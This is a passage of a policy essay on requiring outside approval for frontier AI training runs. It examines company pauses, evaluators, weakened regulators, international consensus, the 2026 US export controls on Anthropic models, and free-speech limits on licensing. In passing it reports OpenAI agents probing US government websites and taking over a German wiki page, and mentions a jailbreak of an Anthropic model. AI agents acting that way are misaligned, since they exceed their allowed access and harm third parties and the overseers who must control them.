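OpenAI's internal rules provided for some disagreement. ETV Bharat reported that under the safety framework OpenAI introduced in December 2023, an advisory group would review the risks, the company's leaders would decide, and the board of directors could reverse their decisions. A director could therefore object to a run, but the advisers couldn't veto it. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework.

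The pause was still real, since OpenAI held back its most valuable work despite intense competition, and for longer than a gesture would have required. The episode also weakens a common argument against outside approval, that a developer can't stop large training runs without ruinous losses. OpenAI stopped some runs for two weeks and held others longer, and it still had a leading model to release afterwards.

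Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it, too, had paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks. It had given up its general promise to pause six months earlier, so a company's written policy may be a poor predictor of what it does. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

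In their press release of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That criticism was already unfair, at least to OpenAI, when they wrote it.

The pauses are less useful as evidence of what a company would do before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in at another company, when stopping also protected OpenAI's reputation and legal position. An approver would more often face a run that looks fine, at a company with a rival close behind, and that company might not stop because of a forecast alone.

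Outsiders also know only about the incidents that companies disclose or that someone else discovers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose it. If a developer decides both what qualifies as an incident and when its response is good enough, nobody can count the runs it should have paused but didn't.

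### Safety cases, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, OpenAI also published the paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for training would have to argue that the run is acceptably safe, including before anyone outside the company can use the model. An outside approver would need to read something close to this.

But somebody has to be able to reject the argument. If OpenAI's own leaders judge the safety case, they have the same power they had on 28 August, though with a better written record of why they used it. Anthropic, which gave up its own promise to pause, says in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. That is very close to an outside approval requirement for the whole industry, and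 it would be one if a third party could hold up a run until it was satisfied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see a run's security and early test results while there is still time to change something. This could deal with much of the problem of companies acting before approval, because they would find it harder to surprise outsiders with a finished run.

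However, an evaluator who works inside the company but may only advise can't stop a run, and one whom the company can replace may hesitate to object. The pledges would come closer to outside approval if a run required the evaluator's consent and the company could neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator. Both companies made their pledges voluntarily and could withdraw them unless a contract or a law prevented it.

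The White House accord gave the government a role but no veto. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

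The accord may make it easier for a worried auditor or director to be heard. A board committee can refuse a run if the company gives it that power, but the company's own board would normally choose the committee's members. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that trained a model against its auditor's advice would not be breaking the law, though it would risk a dispute with the president and some embarrassment.

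## Weakening the body that approves

An approval law can stay in force unchanged while the body that applies it stops working. A president can leave the body's seats empty or dismiss its members, Congress can cut its budget, and the body can hand its work to the companies it supervises. None of these steps requires a vote on whether training runs should need approval. Who benefits depends on which jobs the body can no longer do.

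### Empty seats

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a board's decisions to be valid. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four members for a quorum, which it has lacked since spring 2025. According to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays reporting from The New York Times, only two commissioners remain and more than 300 cases are waiting. In 95 of them, the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court is approaching. Some of those cases may expire even if the commission regains its quorum.

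Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) reported in October that, without a quorum, the FEC couldn't open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal guidance. Its staff still process and publish campaigns' financial reports. So the loss of the quorum has mainly stopped enforcement. Campaigns continue because they don't need the FEC's permission to raise or spend money.

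If the approving body lost its quorum, it couldn't give permission for a training run, so a developer waiting to start would have to keep waiting unless the law treated silence as approval. Once a run was under way, however, the lack of a quorum would help the developer, because the body couldn't vote to halt it.

| What the approver can no longer do | Effect | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new run | The run can't start | Opponents of the run, and rivals that already have permission |
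| Halt a run after a worrying checkpoint | The run continues | The developer |
| Fine a developer for an unapproved run | No penalty, perhaps permanently | The developer |
| Change the compute threshold | The old threshold stays | Depends on which way it needed to move |

Under ControlAI's plan, either the president or the Senate could leave the commission's seats empty. A president who disliked AI could use this to stop every new large run in the country without asking Congress for a ban. A president who favoured the industry would want the seats filled, and so would the developers. One advantage of approval over fines and audits is that it gives companies a reason to keep their supervisor working.

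A smaller quorum would make vacancies less damaging, but it would also let fewer members decide. Congress never set a quorum for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the SEC sets its own. Mondaq's *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule Raises A Larger Question About The Future* (2026) explains that the SEC normally needs three of its five members, but that if fewer than three are in office, the quorum is the number in office. In October it was down to two, both Republicans. Since 2 October, a single commissioner has been able to decide a matter if the others in office are disqualified from it.

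An AI commission with a rule like this could still act with only one member. But a president could get around ControlAI's limit on each party's seats by filling only his own party's, which would let a small, one-sided group grant approvals. A strict quorum, however, lets someone block all approvals.

### Dismissing the members

On 9 July 2026, President Trump dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission and a third resigned, as Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026) reported. The fourth had already left. The commission distributes federal election money and tests and certifies voting systems. Votebeat's *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026) explains that it can take no official action until the president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them. Staff may be able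 to continue routine testing, but anything that needs a commissioners' vote has to wait. Unlike the FEC, this commission grants approvals, so the vacancies could harm a company with a new voting machine as well as voters.

The dismissals came days after the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the leaders of independent agencies. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Rick Hasen, a professor of election law, told Votebeat that it was an open question whether commissions with a built-in party balance might be another exception. ControlAI's commission would have such a balance, but it is unclear whether that would protect its members. Without protection, a new president could replace them all at once, despite their staggered terms.

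There is a democratic argument for letting the president dismiss commissioners. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and a commission that nobody could dismiss might hold up an entire industry without answering to anyone. But a commissioner who expects to lose her job for refusing a favoured company's run may approve it, so the threat of dismissal can change a decision without anyone being dismissed. If a president removed members to prevent a refusal, that would be procedural evasion, because the law gave the decision to the commission.

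Congress could instead give the job to a department with a single head, which can't lose a quorum. Todd Phillips, co-author of a report on federal commissions, said in Federal News Network's *Washington talks a lot about regulations* (2026) that Congress created commissions so that their members would have to negotiate. A commission's chair controls the staff but still has to win over the other members. A department head has no fellow members to win over, so replacing that one person can change every decision.

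The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on a single head in this way. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints an Under Secretary for AI Security to license the organisations that check developers. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before suspending a dangerous model's development, but makes the final decision alone. If the Secretary preferred not to act, a warning from the Under Secretary would not stop the training run.

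A government can also keep an agency and change its job. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, ControlAI's chosen approver, to CAISI, removing "safety" from the name. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. No statute fixed the institute's purpose, so the administration could change it without Congress's agreement. Representative Obernolte, who wants to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, called it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

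### Budgets and expiry dates

Budget cuts can weaken an agency even if its powers stay the same, as happened at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that the agency's funding had fallen by 20 per cent after inflation since 2010, and that it had lost 22 per cent of its staff. From 2010 to 2018, the share of individual tax returns it examined fell by 46 per cent. Taxpayers still had to report their income honestly, but those who didn't were much less likely to be audited.

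An agency can also fall behind without a dramatic cut. According to UA.News, the FEC has gone from 356 employees in 2010 to 255 now, while federal campaign receipts have grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion. Receipts per employee have risen from about $14 million to about $94 million. An AI approver with a flat budget could fall behind in the same way if the number of large training runs grew as quickly as analysts project.

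The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. To protect CAISI's funding, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have let it charge large developers and their auditors fees, up to the cost of its work, and spend them without asking Congress again.

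Charging developers a compulsory fee threatens a regulator's independence less than an ordinary business relationship would, because a developer can't take its money to a more lenient regulator. The draft's expiry date was a greater weakness. The section establishing CAISI would have lapsed three years after enactment, so a committee chair could have closed the centre by never scheduling a bill to renew it.

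### Leaving the checks to the applicant

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long allowed aircraft manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 after leaving much of the review to Boeing. The delegated work included approving MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during testing, and key FAA officials didn't know. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

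Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which could have misled even a regulator that did all its own checking. But an agency that has handed over the detailed work is less likely to notice when a company leaves something out. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and barred it from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

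*Certified Safe* cites American aviation's safety record as a reason to copy the FAA. That record excludes the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes because both involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Still, the same system of delegation produced the good record at home, and no agency could employ enough engineers to repeat every test. Repeating only a sample of the developer's experiments, as *Certified Safe* proposes, is a reasonable compromise, but the agency's staff must understand the model well enough to choose which ones to repeat. If budget cuts drove those people away, the agency could still approve runs, but it would be relying on the developer's word.

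### When developers choose their own reviewers

A company that can choose among several reviewers has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the reviewers know it. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

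For two years from 2009, the researchers changed the audit system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, but it is strong evidence that the old arrangement produced false reports.

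The FRONTIER Act would create a similar market for AI. A "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a firm with a federal licence to judge whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough. The developer would choose the firm, which would report at least every six months. The firm would not decide whether a training run may start. But if Congress later wanted outside approval without building a large agency, it could require a licensed firm's consent to each run, and developers would then choose their own approvers.

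The bill has several protections against a lenient market. Before licensing a firm, the Under Secretary would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The firm would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read the final report and ask for a more favourable one before the government saw it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of firms and threats to their independence.

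The bill has stricter payment rules for a different group of auditors, who check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety plan. It bars developers from making those auditors' fees depend on the result. For the licensed firms, it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. But even a fee fixed in advance doesn't remove the main pressure, because a firm that gives a bad report can still lose next year's contract.

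Few companies would qualify as very large, so losing one client could cost a reviewing firm a large part of its income. The requirement that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is also loose enough to hide leniency. Two honest firms could easily disagree about whether a model meets it, so a developer could pick the more generous firm without anyone lying.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, replies that all the firms would have to meet one public standard and that the government could revoke a firm's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Firms would then compete on better methods, since a firm that competed on leniency could lose its whole business. The bill does require revocation if models that a firm has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the firm identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.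 That exception gives firms a good reason to document the problems they find.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict firm keeps two clients, a lenient one keeps three, and each client brings $10 million in profit a year. Over ten years, the strict firm makes $200 million. The lenient firm makes $30 million a year until it loses its licence, so it expects to earn more than the strict firm unless its chance of losing the licence is above about 9 per cent a year. Catastrophes should be much rarer than that, so revoking licences only after a catastrophe would be too weak a threat.

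The government would have to find lenient assessments before they did any harm. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check a firm's findings, and the government can demand the unredacted evidence. An Under Secretary who had the staff and used these powers could make leniency too risky for firms. But revoking a licence might be hard if only two or three firms had one, because the firm's clients would need someone else to assess them. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since the bill makes licensed firms immune unless wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

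The same official also controls when the system begins. Developers get a year to hire a firm after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence, so a reluctant or understaffed official could delay the duty indefinitely. The June draft avoided this by requiring developers to hire a licensed firm within a year of enactment, but they could not have complied if no such firm existed.

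In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will start too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would also let developers choose their reviewers. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that developers should engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and the companies they assess could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the outcome. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before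 Models Can Be Halted* objects that this creates a conflict of interest. The ban on outcome-based pay meets part of that objection, but evaluators would still hope for another contract, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft bill for concentrating power in one agency under a president friendly to the industry. Developers would benefit from knowing which agency they had to satisfy, but if Commerce did nothing, the judge would never hear the case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

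### When several states have to agree

An international approver can fail without any vacancy, dismissal or budget cut if one member can block its decisions. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 states negotiate arms control treaties, works by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting. It also needs consensus each year to adopt a programme of work, so one state can keep a subject from being negotiated at all.

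In May 2009, after more than a decade of deadlock, the conference adopted a programme that included talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan then objected to the practical arrangements for the talks. The programme lapsed at the end of the year, and the talks never began. The conference has not completed a treaty since 1996. States accept this because each also has a veto, and a nuclear power would probably ignore a treaty adopted against its wishes.

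Consensus gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, 20 members would agree 36 per cent of the time and 65 members less than 4 per cent. States don't decide independently, since allies often object together and a lone objector may give way under pressure. But a larger group still gives an opponent more governments to try to persuade to object.

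For training runs, the effect of a consensus rule depends on whether approval or refusal requires consensus. If all members had to approve each run, one state could block a rival's developer without giving a reason. If all had to agree to refuse a run, a state could protect its own developer by objecting to the refusal.

A veto over appointments can disable an approver that is otherwise well protected. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings on trade disputes unless every member agrees to reject them, so a losing country can't block a ruling alone. But members choose the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, which let the United States block new appointments, arguing that the judges had exceeded their authority. In December 2019, the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. Since then, a country that loses a dispute has been able to keep the ruling from taking effect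 by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. As at the FEC, the shortage of members mostly stopped enforcement.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators first require notice of large training runs, then risk assessments, and eventually approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. An International AI Agency would check the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This would need fewer joint decisions, because states would have to agree on whether a regulator was good enough but not on every run.

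The agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board decides most questions by majority vote. In February 2006, the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. Under a consensus rule, any of the three opponents could have blocked the report. Majority voting protected only the board's finding, because the Security Council's permanent members could still veto any action that followed. Belfield's chip restrictions might be easier to enforce, because only one to three companies supply what is needed at many steps of the supply chain. The few governments with authority over those companies could act without waiting for others, though they could also decline to act against an ally.

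In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would ban the largest runs instead of putting them to a vote. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A member could not get a larger run approved by obstructing decisions, because the ban would stay in place until members agreed to change it.

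A member that broke the ban could still benefit from obstruction if the coalition couldn't agree on whether a violation had occurred or what to do about it. With the United States and China leading, the coalition could not easily outvote either one, whatever the formal rule, because either could withdraw and take much of the world's computing power with it.

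## Delay and discretion used against developers

An approver can also block a developer without deciding on the merits. It can let an application sit, keep its standard secret, or make an informal request that a company is afraid to turn down. None of these leaves a reasoned refusal for the company to challenge. The best evidence comes from the United States in 2026, when the government held back the release of models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Those controls didn't apply to training, and both companies could keep training without permission while they waited.

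### A voluntary review

On 21 May 2026, President Trump put off signing an executive order on the review of new AI models. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one version gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump said the order "could've been a blocker". Twelve days later he signed a text that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

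The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were covered. Under the framework, a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners.

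The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore can't read a licensing power into that section, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

The order also has gaps that would be serious in a compulsory scheme. It sets no deadline for the NSA to say whether a model is covered, or for the government to agree to a list of partners. As is standard in executive orders, it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose review ran to 60 days could not sue over the extra 30 days.

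### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce used one of those other powers and put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not identify foreign users and employees in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

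Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe what led to the controls. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify cutting off so many users, and Commerce then imposed the controls.

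White House officials first told Wired that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. Commerce eventually settled for much less. On 26 June it let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute. In its letter to the company, Commerce wrote that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

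Eighteen days was long enough to hurt other businesses. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what legal basis it had for its action.

Commerce made a decision but published no technical standard. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic claimed that officials had helped test the model and assured the company that the model was safe.

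A reviewer who had to give reasons might have required the extra safeguard and left the models online. But Anthropic had already refused a request to withdraw them, and the shutdown may be why it fixed the flaw in under three weeks. Without the government's findings, outsiders can't tell how dangerous the jailbreak was, so they don't know whether a proper review would have ended differently.

### The request to OpenAI

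OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reprints the company's explanation that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the models to everyone. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the announcement, that the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch.

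Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, so it had no order to appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it model applies here with the roles reversed. The government made the offer, and OpenAI had to compare it with what might happen if it refused. If the alternative was to lose the product for weeks, with no published standard for getting it back, a limited launch was clearly better. OpenAI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it found the request reasonable.

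### Was the August deadline missed?

The 60 days for designing the voluntary framework ended on 1 August. The administration appears to have finished the framework and kept it secret, although some reports say it missed the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirms that the text was final and that a meeting with industry would follow on Tuesday, 4 August. Both accounts depend on the White House's word. The framework evidently exists, but officials could have finished it a day or two late without anyone outside knowing.

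Secrecy affects some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A company that has read the rules can prepare for the review, but others may not learn that the rules cover their models until they are ready to launch.

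The reviews can be secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say that a review took place. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the government's records. By mid-September it had received 132 pages, almost all redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

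The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Nothing since then suggests that the White House has released it.

The administration has meanwhile been working on the separate accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Developers can't learn from these steps what the secret framework requires.

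The government's testing centre, CAISI, has also become harder to observe. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A developer that needed its permission would have reason to worry about both delays and politically motivated decisions.

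### Three kinds of objection

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the informal system may be worse. He expects any approval body to face political pressure and lobbying from the companies it regulates. But a formal body would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, under powers Congress had defined. The White House can pick whichever legal tool is available and negotiate in private.

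In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro objects to requiring approval at all. He argues that companies develop models in months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He also expects technical decisions to become political once a company needs the government's permission. He adds that foreign developers would carry on regardless, and anyone could download the models they published. He would rather give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with their developers.

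The events of 2026 support Castro's point about politics better than his point about speed. The two episodes lasted 18 and 12 days, far less than the years he fears, although the officials weren't running a full approval process. Even a short delay during training could be expensive, because the developer would have to pay for idle chips. Eighteen days is about a quarter of a run lasting ten or eleven weeks.

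The political risk is harder to dismiss because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. The Department of Defense had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. There is no public evidence that the dispute led Commerce to act against Fable and Mythos. But without a published standard, Anthropic had no way to compare its treatment with anyone else's, and it was hard for the government to prove it had been fair.

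Castro is also president of ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which attacked the Sanders–Casar bill when its sponsors announced it. ITIF argued that a ban on more advanced AI would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and give China an advantage. An approval rule that lets acceptable runs proceed would sacrifice less than a ban. But an approver that took years to answer could do much the same harm as a ban, and so could the bill's open-ended pause.

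The Center for American Progress objects that the president took control of model releases in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. With that control, the government could, for example, make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

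Two of the critics, from opposite sides of politics, want a statute. Its effect on developers would depend on whether the government could still use its informal tools. If Commerce could still impose export controls on a model after the approver had approved it, developers would have to satisfy two bodies, one of which has no published standard. The Center's proposed safeguards would apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal power the government used.

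### What has delayed AI products in Europe

There is broader evidence from Europe on whether regulation slows AI down, though it too concerns the release of models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 per cent of them in the EU later than in the United States or not at all, and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

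GovAI tentatively blames 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly on regulation and nine on other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or video seem to have had more trouble than text products. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

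That last finding is the most relevant to an approver because it suggests that unclear standards can delay products even when nobody has forbidden them. The companies were uncertain about a general law, and some of them waited. They needed no permit, so the study doesn't show how long an approval process would take.

The delays also became less common over time. GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules or the companies had become better at complying. In the most striking case, Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model available, reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, but software developers could use it from the start.

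GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. It is too early to be confident, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and became enforceable after the data ended. The method also compares Europe with the United States, so it would record no delay if an American approver held back a model everywhere at once. GovAI does mention the export controls on Fable and Mythos, and suggests that US national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle for European users than European regulation.

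### When a model might count as speech

Castro's comparison with publishing raises a constitutional question. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against the US government, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. A drug company can't use this protection to avoid needing FDA approval, because a pill isn't speech. An AI developer has a better argument, though its strength depends on what the government restricts.

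Mark and Scher (2025) examine the question in detail in *Governing AI R&D*. They favour strong regulation, and Scher works at MIRI, which drafted the international ban described above. They begin with Daniel Bernstein, an academic who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it, because export law treated encryption as a weapon. He argued that the licence requirement restricted his speech. A district court and a federal appeals court agreed, but the appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The decision isn't binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

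The distinction gives different answers for different parts of an AI model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, because trillions of numbers don't convey an idea from one person to another. They think it probably also protects a model's outputs, both as the user's speech and as something that others have a right to hear.

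A release gate would therefore affect speech fairly directly, because it would stop people from using a model to write and read. The free-speech argument is weaker for a training run, because the computation happens inside a data centre and publishes nothing. A developer could reply that controlling the tools of speech also controls speech. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1983, when it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a compute threshold would apply equally to a chatbot and a model that predicts the weather.

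### Prior restraint and Freedman v. Maryland

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two forms. In the classic form, the government forbids a particular publication. Courts presume this is unconstitutional, and the government must show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

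The administrative form is a licensing scheme, under which people may speak only after an official approves. Courts allow some of these schemes if they have proper safeguards. Mark and Scher think an approval rule for AI would fall into this group, while a moratorium would come closer to the classic form. If so, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would be easier to challenge than the approval system meant to follow it.

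The safeguards come mostly from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case from 1965. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the Court overturned his conviction because the law gave cinema owners too little protection against a slow or mistaken board. Under the ruling, a censorship scheme needs three things:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed period. Until then, the law may keep the film off the screen.
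- A court must be able to review a refusal promptly.
- The censor must go to court to keep the film off the screen, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it.

Mark and Scher include clear standards in their own list of safeguards, citing decisions against officials who could refuse permits for any reason they liked. Deadlines can also fail as a safeguard. Dallas required adult businesses to have a licence and told the police to decide within 30 days, but the police couldn't issue one until other departments had inspected the premises, and those inspections had no deadline. In 1990 the Court held that the 30 days were no real limit. A body approving AI training runs would have the same problem if it could pause its deadline by repeatedly asking questions, as FERC did.

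In a 2002 case about permits for large gatherings in Chicago's parks, the Court said that a permit scheme doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards if it regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content. Such a scheme still needs adequate standards and effective court review.

The government also needs stronger reasons for a rule that depends on the content of speech. A content-neutral rule has to be substantially related to an important public interest, while a content-based rule has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling one, a test that few survive. An approval scheme for AI could contain both kinds. Counting operations is content-neutral, but refusing a model because it would explain how to make a biological weapon looks like a judgment about content. Mark and Scher believe the government could still win such a case. They point to a 2010 ruling in which the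 Supreme Court let Congress ban training and advice for terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

### What this would do to deemed refusal

If *Freedman* applied, deemed refusal would be hard to defend, because the government would have given no reasons and the developer would have to sue.

In the earlier example of the office with four applications, three would be deemed refused on day 90 because the office hadn't finished reviewing them. If those developers sued, the government would have to justify refusing plans it hadn't fully examined, and would probably lose. A judge might then order the office to approve the runs, which would have the same result as deemed approval, delayed by the length of the case.

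| Rule for a late decision | Likely position if *Freedman* applies in full |
|---|---|
| No deadline, as in *Certified Safe* | Very weak, because the developer may wait forever |
| A deadline that the approver can keep pausing | Weak, for the reason the Dallas scheme failed |
| Deemed refusal, and the developer must sue and prove its case | Weak, because the burden is on the wrong side |
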